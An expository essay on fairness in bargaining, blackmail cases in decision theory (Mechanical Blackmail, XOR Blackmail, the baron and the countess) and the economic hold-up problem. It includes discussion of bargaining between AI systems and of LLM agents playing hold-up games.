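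How often such disagreements occur depends on whether the two sides agree on what is fair. Arbital suggests the Shapley value, a standard from game theory that gives each party the average amount it adds to the groups it could join. In the ultimatum game, each player gets 5, since neither can get anything alone. According to Arbital, nobody has derived such a standard of fairness from first principles. People's behaviour also varies with place and circumstances. Among the small-scale societies in Falk's summary, the average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who refused only one of 21 offers, to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. The Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused 10 of 25 offers, although the average offer there was 38%. In another experiment, Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as the responder. Proposers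 then tended to offer about a third of the money, and hardly any offered half.

It is also unclear what stops a responder from exaggerating her fair share. Suppose she claims 6, and the proposer offers 5 because he thinks an equal split is fair. She accepts with about 80% probability, so she gets about 4 on average, when claiming 5 would have got her 5. Arbital concludes that claiming more than others consider fair doesn't benefit a responder. But this assumes that the proposer keeps to his own idea of fairness. If he instead makes the offer that is best for him given her policy, he will offer 6, and she would have done even better by claiming 9. A proposer who expects responders to exaggerate has a reason to ignore their policies when making his offer.

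### Can a responder determine the other side's demand?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) makes this the main objection to graded refusal as a general solution to bargaining between advanced AI systems. DiGiovanni argues that even if everyone who wants a fair division agrees on what it is, graded refusal prevents conflict only if one of two further assumptions holds.

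The responder's policy assumes that the proposer will choose his demand as a best response to it. But she refuses to adapt to his demand, because a responder who adapts is easy to exploit, so she can't be very confident that he won't refuse to adapt to her policy for the same reason. He may expect many agents to give in to a demand that nothing can change, and so commit to keeping $8 without finding out what she will do. If she then follows her policy, she will reject his offer about 38% of the time, and each time they will lose the whole $10.

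The other assumption is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the fair policy. DiGiovanni thinks that if they have to commit before communicating, this would require them to share a decision procedure and to reason that their own choice settles the others' choices. Sharing a decision theory is not enough, since two agents with the same theory may model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence. They also may not converge on the most effective way to bargain, because that depends on whom they expect to meet. And they may face an important negotiation before they are very good at bargaining.

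A defender of the policy can reply that a proposer doesn't need to share the responder's decision procedure to make a fair offer. He might read her code and see that she will probably refuse a low offer, or know from experience that most agents refuse them. Either gives him an ordinary causal reason to offer 5, even if he is a causal reasoner. A proposer who commits to a low offer before checking how she is likely to respond won't have this reason, though he takes a serious risk by committing. DiGiovanni accepts that fair demands are safer because more kinds of agents will agree to them, and expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but objects to treating this as guaranteed.

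Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when two ideas of fairness conflict. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair. If the other side disagrees, it concedes in steps that leave both sides worse off, but it loses more at each step than the other side does. If the fair outcome gives each side 100, for example, the next might give 98 to the side making the concession and 99 to the other, followed by 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two series of concessions should meet at an outcome that wastes something but is still better than no deal. Neither side gains by demanding more at the start, because each concession the other makes leaves it slightly worse off.

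DiGiovanni agrees that this procedure works if both sides adopt it, but doubts that both always will. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, bargains with one called Clippy, whose goals conflict with them. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more, so Clippy does better by staying out. Friendly could try to prevent this by promising to make the same demand whether or not Clippy takes part. To believe the promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

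## Why does a readiness to pay invite threats?

The proposer in an ultimatum game always makes some offer, so the responder's policy can affect only its size. A blackmailer can choose to make no threat at all. A responsive threatener is a blackmailer who makes a threat only when he expects the target to give in. A causal reasoner gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in would be less bad for her than the threatened harm, so a responsive threatener who knows how she reasons has a reason to threaten her.

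### Mechanical Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrated this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of the system's source code and can predict exactly what it will do. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, it stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the system can stop it. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

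Yudkowsky and Soares simplified the story and called it Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts her perfectly and starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. The program then notifies her by letter.

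When the letter arrives, a causal reasoner compares two numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{pay}),\ \text{letter}] = -1{,}000$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{refuse}),\ \text{letter}] = -1{,}000{,}000$$

Nothing she does now can affect whether the blackmailer started the program, so she takes it as running in both cases, and she pays.

The blackmailer made his own calculation before he sent the letter:

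| His prediction | His payoff if he starts the program | His payoff if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She will pay | 1,000 | 0 |
| She will refuse | −1,000,000 | 0 |

He starts the program against a causal reasoner and leaves a refuser alone, so the causal reasoner loses $1,000 and the refuser loses nothing. If the causal reasoner had foreseen this, she would have paid up to $1,000 for a way to bind herself to refuse, but doing so no longer helps once she has the letter.

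Without the program, his threat to publish would not be credible. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) found that a threatener who cannot bind himself cannot extract any money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. The program binds him to publish if she refuses and not to publish if she pays.

### The evidential reasoner pays too

An evidential reasoner would also pay, for the same reason she would sell the house to the buyer with the bet. Once she has the letter, refusing is no evidence that the program isn't running, so she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

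Both agents give in because they treat the threat they have received as settled and choose the best response to it, so the weakness does not come from causal reasoning alone. An updateless version of either agent would follow the policy that looked best before any letter arrived. It would refuse to pay, because that policy would lead the blackmailer to leave the agent alone.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) also refuses, even after receiving the letter. She compares what would happen if her decision procedure chose to pay on receiving the letter with what would happen if it chose to refuse. If it chose to pay, the blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it chose to refuse, he would have predicted that and not started the program, so she would lose nothing.

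This looks like ignoring evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter does affect what she does, because it determines whether she is choosing her response to getting a letter or her response to not getting one. On their view, she should also consider that she might have observed something different if her response were different. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, he never sends her a letter, so she never has to refuse.

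### How accurate does the blackmailer have to be?

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing has a cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that he wrongly predicts payment from someone who would refuse, and suppose that he always recognises someone who would pay. The expected losses from the two policies are

$$L(\text{pay}) = 1{,}000 \qquad L(\text{refuse}) = \varepsilon \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

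Refusing is better if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001, or 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example and then say that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%. But with their payoffs, refusing at that rate would cost only $110 on average, so she should refuse by an even wider margin. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 and she should pay.

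In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm. For the stock-market system it is 100/150, so refusing is the better policy unless the researcher mistakes more than two-thirds of refusers for payers. If the blackmailer in the other story asked for only $10, the threshold would fall to 0.001%. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the more reliably the predictor must recognize refusers for refusal to be the better policy.

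These figures assume that the blackmailer at least tries to predict how the target will respond. If he would make the threat whatever he expected her to do, refusing would not deter him.

### Blackmail that works only on an evidential reasoner

In another case, the causal reasoner refuses and only the evidential reasoner pays. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or if there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR Blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are that the house has termites and that she will pay.

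The homeowner's policy determines when she gets the letter:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She pays if she gets a letter** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **She refuses if she gets a letter** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An evidential reasoner who has the letter looks only at the two cells in which a letter arrives. She pays, because she loses $1,000 in the cell where she pays and has no termites, and $1,000,000 in the cell where she refuses and has termites.

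Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set out the causal reasoner's calculation. The termites are either there or not before she acts, so

$$P(\text{termites} \mid do(\text{pay})) = P(\text{termites} \mid do(\text{refuse})) = P(\text{termites})$$

Paying leaves her $1,000 worse off whatever this probability is, so she refuses. An FDT agent also refuses, because her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

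A policy of paying can be very expensive. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the stock-market system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. If the system would refuse, its expected loss is $0.6 million, all from the possible scandal. If it would pay, it also loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal, for a total expected loss of $100.2 million.

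Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply to cases like this with the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who knows her own inclinations already has whatever evidence her act could give her. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help here, since an evidential reasoner with perfect self-knowledge still pays. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the case counts against the theory, but they prefer an example without such an exotic predictor, in which a prisoner pays to rig a light that would otherwise give him evidence about whether his captors are going to torture him. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, includes XOR Blackmail among the problems that have produced decades of debate and no consensus.

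Despite its name, XOR Blackmail contains no threat in the sense used so far, because the predictor did not cause the termites and will not remove them if the homeowner pays. Paying would only be evidence that her house has no termites, which gives a causal reasoner no reason to pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, a causal reasoner pays because the payment stops the program. Causal reasoners are thus exposed to blackmailers who can do harm, and evidential reasoners are exposed to these as well as to predictors like the one in XOR Blackmail.

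### When is a threat worth making?

Few real blackmailers are perfect predictors, so they have to weigh what they might gain against what they would lose if the target refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a post about how to make extortion less attractive, divides a one-off case into three moves. First, the threatener chooses whether to make a threat and how large to make it. Then the target gives in or refuses. Finally, the threatener carries out the threat or doesn't. If he has bound himself in advance, as in Mechanical Blackmail, this last move is automatic after a refusal.

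Let $p$ be the probability that the target gives in, $g$ what the threatener then gains, and $c$ what it costs him to carry out the threat. If making the threat costs nothing in itself, he expects to gain from it when

$$pg-(1-p)c>0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p>\frac{c}{g+c}$$

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer gains $g$ = $1,000 if the target pays and loses $c$ = $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so he has to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay. The researcher with the virus stands to gain $100 million and lose $150 million, so he would need to be only 60% sure if he cared only about the average result.

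The blackmailer also chooses how much to demand. A causal reasoner who is certain that the program is running would pay anything up to $1,000,000 to stop it. If he asks her for $999,000, he needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure that she will pay. Her willingness to pay large sums therefore makes the threat more profitable, and worth trying even for a blackmailer who can't predict her very well.

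A bluff might also succeed. With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, she will pay if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the harm would follow a refusal.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture later published by RAND, an American research organisation, Ellsberg (1968) described four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear (or be) irrational. All four can work on a causal reasoner, because each can raise the probability she gives to the harm. Ellsberg thought that blackmail was ultimately an art, because each side can only estimate what the other stands to gain or lose. The $p$ in the condition above is likewise the threatener's own estimate, so he may threaten someone who was never going to pay.

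Still, the condition roughly predicts who attracts threats. A wealthy target who values something that others can damage with little loss to themselves is attractive even if she often refuses, because $g$ is large and $c$ is small. When carrying out the threat would mean a large loss for the threatener, he will look for someone whose compliance he can be almost sure of, such as a causal reasoner whose values and code are open to inspection. An equally wealthy target with the same values is safer if her response is hard to predict.

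Other people's policies matter too. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail recognises everyone who would pay but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, and he starts the program against everyone he expects to pay. If a fraction $r$ of possible targets would refuse, his average gain per target is

$$1{,}000(1-r)-900r$$

This is positive only if $r$ is below about 53%. If more people than that would refuse, the blackmailer does better to give up blackmail altogether, which also protects those who would have paid. If fewer would refuse, he continues, and sometimes a refuser loses $1,000,000 because he mistook her for one of the payers who make blackmail worthwhile.

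### The baron and the countess

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Stuart Armstrong wrote up a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess are having an affair, and both would lose 100 if it became public. The baron wants the countess to pay him 10 to keep quiet. He has four tactics, depending on whether he reveals the affair if she pays and whether he reveals it if she doesn't.

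| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron works out how the countess would reply to each tactic if she knew about it, and chooses blackmail because it gives him the most. She takes his tactic as fixed and pays. Armstrong also wrote them as short computer programs that can read each other's code. The countess's program runs the baron's and correctly predicts which tactic he will choose. She therefore predicts him as well as he predicts her, but she still loses. The baron gains because only he considers how the other's choice would change with his own.

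Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same vantage over the person choosing the boxes. Two agents can't have it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other treats its choice as fixed. But a third party can have it over the baron. If the countess's brother tells him, "If you blackmail my sister, I will shoot you", and the baron takes this as given, he will keep quiet.

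One commenter objected that the model leaves out most of the difficulty, because it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do. This is a good objection to applying the model to human blackmailers. It is weaker for programs that can read each other's code, though each would still have to verify that the other was running the code it had read.

### What does it mean to commit first?

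Another commenter asked why the countess couldn't have committed never to give in to blackmail. The first answer was that whoever commits first wins, so her commitment would help only if the baron knew about it before he threatened her. If all commitments are public, his threat shows that she hadn't made one.

A second commenter replied that there is no "first" in committing. An agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, so it can't make a commitment at some later moment, only reveal what it was always going to do. Others objected that a program can rewrite its own code and then really will behave differently. But this need not help the baron. If the countess would refuse to pay a baron who had rewritten himself in order to threaten her, and he can see this in her code, he has no reason to do it. (Retro Blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein, concerns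 a target that can rewrite itself only after the blackmailer has read its original code.)

Part of this dispute is about words. The baron profits if the countess would pay and he can find this out before he binds himself, regardless of when either of them formally committed. In Mechanical Blackmail, the target's way of making decisions existed before the blackmailer started the program, and he based his prediction on it. A reliable refuser is therefore as safe from him as someone who had signed a contract to refuse. A causal reasoner's response was just as settled beforehand, but that response was to pay. The order of events matters more if the baron can't read the countess's code, because he then can't learn that she would refuse unless she tells him before he binds himself.

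One commenter suggested a general rule that if you wish you could go back and change your code to commit yourself to an act, you should just do that act. A causal reasoner can't follow this rule. She may well wish she had been the kind of agent who refuses, but refusing now would cost her $1,000,000. Whether this makes paying irrational is a separate question. According to the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, the standard view is that blackmail is one of the situations in which it would be better to be irrational.

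In the discussion, Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's conclusion was too strong. The model shows that a countess built in a particular way can be blackmailed, but another countess could simply refuse to pay whatever the baron did. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another participant answered that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that did this reliably.

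Simply refusing also protects the countess only from a baron who takes her refusal into account before he commits to his threat. One of the last commenters imagined her committing to reveal the affair herself if he blackmailed her, and him committing to blackmail her no matter what. They would then keep making commitments against each other until one gave in or both were miserable.

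## What does the hold-up problem in economics add?

A blackmailer gets money from a causal reasoner by threatening to harm her. In the hold-up problem, which economists have long studied, someone gives in for much the same reason, although nobody threatens any harm. One party makes an investment that is worth little outside a particular relationship, and the other party then demands better terms.

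Suppose a supplier can spend 60 to make a part that is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else, and the two haven't agreed on a price. Once she has made the part, the buyer makes a final offer of 10. The supplier can't recover the 60 whatever she does, so she accepts, like the responder in an ultimatum game.

| What happens | Supplier's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the part and refuses his offer | −60 | 0 |
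| She makes the part and he pays 10 | −50 | 90 |
| She makes the part and he pays 50 | −10 | 50 |
| She makes the part and he pays 80 | 20 | 20 |
| She never makes the part | 0 | 0 |

Even if the buyer splits the 100 equally, the supplier loses 10. If she expects less than 60 for the part, she won't make it, and they lose the surplus of 40 they could have shared. If buyers always paid half the value, suppliers would turn down every such part that cost between 50 and 100 to make.

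### What happens when people play this game

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, ran this game with students in Stockholm, using Swedish kronor. In one version the players could not communicate. In another the supplier could send a written message, and in the third the buyer could.

| | No messages | Supplier writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who invested | 14 of 40 (35%) | 21 of 33 (64%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
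| Average offer | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Average profit of those who invested | −13 | −6 | 9 |

Selfish players should never invest, with or without messages. In fact a third of suppliers invested even without them, and the most common offer they received was 80, which divides the surplus of 40 equally. But on average investing paid only when the buyer could write. (The rise in investment was statistically significant only when the supplier could write.)

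Buyers' promises were much more reliable than suppliers' threats. Ten of the sixteen investments in the last version followed an explicit promise to pay 70 or 80, and the buyers kept all ten promises. In the version where suppliers wrote, nine of those who invested threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Five of their buyers offered less anyway, and only one of those five suppliers carried out the threat.

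Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by a dislike of inequality combined with a dislike of breaking one's word. Suppose the buyer offers 50. If the supplier accepts, she ends up with −10 and he gets 50. If she refuses, she has −60 and he has 0. He is 60 ahead of her either way, so refusing costs her 50 and makes the outcome no fairer. If she loses $\alpha$ for every krona by which he is ahead, and has made no threat, she accepts any offer of at least

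$$\frac{100\,\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

This is below 50 however large $\alpha$ is, so her resentment alone can't make an investment that costs 60 profitable. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, she holds out for 25, as a responder with the same preferences would in the ultimatum game. A buyer's sense of fairness can make the investment profitable. In this model, a buyer who loses more than 0.5 for every krona by which he is ahead will offer 80 of his own accord.

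### How one party comes to depend on another

The term "hold-up" comes from the robbery of travellers. According to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2016), the economist John Commons was already using it in 1924 for extreme but legal bargaining. The classic modern account is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978).

In the main example Klein and his co-authors give, a printer installs a press that costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, so the printer breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut his payment to just over $3,500 and still keep the printer's services. The paper calls the $2,000 at risk an appropriable quasi-rent. Without the second publisher,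 $3,000 would be at risk, because the printer's best alternative would be to move the press, which would then be worth only $1,000 a day.

The printer can also hold up the publisher. If a newspaper has no other way to print tomorrow's edition, the printer might invent a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues think this helps explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere, generally don't. People who fear a hold-up may also waste money on standby equipment or avoid useful investments. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) describes a supplier who is reluctant to adopt a cheaper production method because his clients would then demand lower prices.

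The publisher doesn't have to deceive anyone, although Oliver Williamson, another founder of this field, defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, argues that a hold-up requires only a change that the contract doesn't cover and a gain from exploiting it that outweighs any damage to one's reputation.

### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

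The most famous example of a hold-up, General Motors' dispute with Fisher Body, may not have been a hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but for five years a voting trust prevented it from using them to control the company. In the account by Klein and colleagues, the contract protected Fisher's investment but left General Motors dependent on Fisher. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. General Motors thought Fisher's prices were too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' plants. General Motors ended the dispute by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926. In later articles, Klein added that Fisher had deliberately used too much labour and put its plants far away, because the contract paid it 17.6% on top of the extra costs.

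Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that the body plants Fisher Body built between 1922 and 1925 stood near General Motors plants, and that General Motors had paid for at least one of them. By 1925 three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board and one of them ran Cadillac, so Coase thought it ludicrous to suppose that they were sabotaging the company. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, found that General Motors bought Fisher Body largely because General Motors' managers feared the brothers would leave.

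Klein now accepts that the plants were close together, but maintains that Fisher held up General Motors in 1922. General Motors had asked for smaller plants next to its own, and Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay for half of the new investment. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher's profits rose. In Klein's view, well-informed parties will usually agree on the efficient location for a plant, so a hold-up affects who pays for the plant rather than where it is built.

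Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant, replies that the contract didn't say who should pay for such plants. General Motors could have gone elsewhere if Fisher had turned down its orders. Fisher also had good reason to ask for compensation, because moving production out of Detroit would have weakened its position with other customers. Brooks wonders whether any fact could refute Klein's version. The payments alone can't show whether Klein is right, because an ordinary disagreement about an unforeseen cost might have led to the same payments.

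Coase accepted that hold-ups could happen. He had described the risk in a 1932 letter, while visiting American factories as a student, but businessmen told him they could deal with it by contract. A. O. Smith made car frames with machinery largely specialised for General Motors, and the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. If Coase is right, hold-ups are rare partly because people anticipate them and protect themselves.

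### Contracts, ownership and hostages

A long-term contract prevents the buyer from making a new offer after the supplier has invested. If they agree on a price of 80 before she spends the 60, and a court will enforce it, each of them gains 20. But no contract covers everything that might happen, and enforcing one can be slow. Klein and colleagues report that the American company Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the resulting lawsuits, and customers who settled had accepted much less than the contracts entitled them to.

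The buyer can also pay for the specialised equipment himself, one of the solutions businessmen described to Coase. If he pays the 60, the supplier loses nothing by refusing a low price for her work, and he can take the equipment to someone else if she asks too much.

Buying the whole company goes further. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to make every decision that a contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so he gets a larger share of the profit from the extra copies. If the publisher owns it, she gets the larger share, but the printer has less reason to invest in the business. The owner can't promise to interfere only when it would be useful, because ownership covers the decisions that nobody could specify in advance. A merger therefore protects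 one side's investment but weakens the other side's incentive to invest. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), the theory that Hart developed with Grossman and John Moore implies that if an asset is productive only with one particular person, that person should own it.

Another solution is for each side to give the other a hostage, meaning something it will lose if it behaves badly. The buyer might deposit 80 with a third party and forfeit it if he pays less than 80 for a finished part. If he then offered only 10, he would save 70 but lose the deposit of 80. The house buyer also used a forfeit, but to stop himself from paying more.

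Klein and colleagues describe how Tastee-Freez, an ice-cream chain, made its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. If the chain dropped a franchisee for poor quality, it took back the part, and the remaining equipment lost much of its resale value. But this also gave the chain power over franchisees who had done nothing wrong, so the exchange is safer if both sides have something to lose.

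### Option contracts and renegotiation

A fixed price doesn't help if the supplier can save money by delivering something worse and no court can verify the quality. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested contracts for this situation with 960 participants. A seller could spend 8 to raise the value of an item to the buyer from 10 to 22. If the price was fixed at 15, the seller had no reason to spend the 8, and a buyer who foresaw this would refuse to sign a contract to pay 15 for an item worth 10.

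An option contract gives the buyer the right to buy at 15. He uses it only if the item is worth more than 15 to him, so the seller spends 8 on the improvement and earns 7. But this works in theory only if the contract rules out any other sale. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, he will offer almost nothing, and a seller who has already spent the 8 will accept.

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same games. The table compares how often the seller invested in their study and in the earlier experiment with human participants.

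| Agreement before the investment | Prediction for selfish players | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no other sale allowed | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, buyer may make a new offer | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

People invested more with a renegotiable option than with no contract, even though the buyer could set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changed what the parties felt entitled to. A seller who expected 15 might reject a much lower price out of resentment, and a buyer who feared this would offer more.

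The AI agents showed no such resentment. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues told 768 AI sellers that they had already invested, and offered them either 1 or half of what they had spent. All accepted, and one gave the reason that "rejecting buys no future leverage". Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change whether sellers invested. However, these were one-off games without real discussion, and the human figures come from a different experiment.

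The results also depended on who made the final offer. When the seller made it, every AI seller invested without a contract, because the buyer would pay almost the full 22. None invested with the renegotiable option, because the buyer could insist on paying 15. That would have left the seller with 7, less than the 9 or 10 available for an unimproved item. A contract designed to protect an investment can therefore discourage it if the investor already has the stronger bargaining position.

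### How far the comparison with causal decision theory goes

Like the target of Mechanical Blackmail, the supplier who accepts 10 takes the past as fixed, and the buyer can foresee that she will give in. Because she can foresee this too, she may turn down the project before any bargaining starts, even though it would have benefited both of them. If she could bind herself to refuse anything below 80, and the buyer knew this, she could safely make the part.

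A causal reasoner can also lose when she is the buyer. The driver who leaves her in the desert because she wouldn't pay him in town is protecting himself from a hold-up, since the journey is his investment. If suppliers could recognise a buyer who would reliably pay 80 after delivery, they would make parts for her without a contract, which they wouldn't do for a selfish causal reasoner.

But ignoring sunk costs is standard advice and isn't peculiar to CDT, so an evidential reasoner would accept the 10 too. The buyer doesn't have to study the supplier's decision procedure, because almost anyone who cares only about money would rather have 10 than nothing, whereas the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail has to be almost certain of his prediction. The buyer also doesn't have to threaten any harm. If the sale falls through, the supplier loses only what she had already chosen to spend. The buyer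 may not need to commit himself, since ordinary bargaining that ends in an equal split is enough to stop her from investing.

A hold-up also differs from blackmail because both sides want to prevent it. Before the supplier spends anything, the buyer and supplier have a surplus of 40 to share, so the buyer is willing to sign a contract that a court can enforce against him. A blackmailer's threat creates no surplus, and he has no reason to sign away a threat he expects to profit from.

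## Is giving in a flaw of the reasoning or of the situation?

Economists who study hold-ups look for better contracts and forms of ownership. They don't usually say that the supplier reasons badly when she accepts less for a part than it cost her to make. Critics of causal decision theory do say this about the target who pays in Mechanical Blackmail. Their argument has three premises:

1. Agents with a disposition to refuse (a settled tendency to do so) do better than agents with a disposition to pay.
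2. The rational disposition is whichever one does best for the agents who have it.
3. The rational act is whichever one the rational disposition leads to.

If all three claims are true, paying is irrational, even for someone who already has the blackmailer's letter. The first is true when blackmailers predict well who would refuse and leave those people alone. Philosophers disagree mainly about the other two.

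### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument is older than the blackmail cases. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with $1,000,000, and they ask those who take both boxes why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational choices, irrational people will get rich. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* agrees. A causal reasoner who finds the opaque box empty never had a choice about getting the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since choosing irrationally doesn't cause the reward.

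A blackmailer who predicts how his targets will respond punishes those who would pay before they choose, by sending them letters. A refuser who never got a letter therefore had better options than a payer who did. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a player who took both boxes similarly tells a richer rival that comparing their winnings is unfair, because the rival had more money available to take.

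This defence rejects the premise that the most profitable disposition is the rational one. The philosopher James Joyce supported it with an analogy, which Yudkowsky and Soares summarise. In the analogy, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be pointless because it can't remove the lesion, just as taking one box can't put money in that box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal reasoner treats the two cases differently if she can act early enough. She would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but she wouldn't bind herself to give up smoking, however early the offer came, because that would never affect the cancer.

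Lewis conceded that his defence wouldn't persuade an evidential reasoner. He tried to imagine a predictor who rewards whichever choice evidential decision theory calls irrational, and found that no such predictor is possible. If the theory calls taking one box irrational, the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take one box. Taking one box is then excellent news, so the theory must call it rational. Labelling two-boxing irrational leads to the same contradiction. If the theory is indifferent, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and the theory can't be indifferent. An evidential reasoner can therefore consistently deny that anyone can richly reward irrationality, except by surprise, and a causal reasoner can consistently say the opposite. Lewis called this a standoff. In *Richness and Rationality*, Bales (2018) also concludes that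 the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

Evidential reasoners can't use the argument about Mechanical Blackmail, because they pay too. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which they do worse than causal reasoners. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal reasoner ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and should finish about $7 ahead. An evidential reasoner always bets on the Red Sox, because that wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. She should finish about $7 behind. If wealth is the test of a theory, neither standard theory passes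 in every case.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends giving in with a case where someone can pay a blackmailer $1 once to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible. The victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse because a refuser probably wouldn't have received the threat. Schwarz replies that she has already received it and can't change that now.

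An FDT agent would refuse only in some versions of this case. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses only when the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. So a refuser would almost never face the choice Schwarz describes. One of his readers similarly argued that the situations in which FDT does worse are rarer than those in which it does better. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish agents often do better on average with FDT. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and that CDT usually does better by that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

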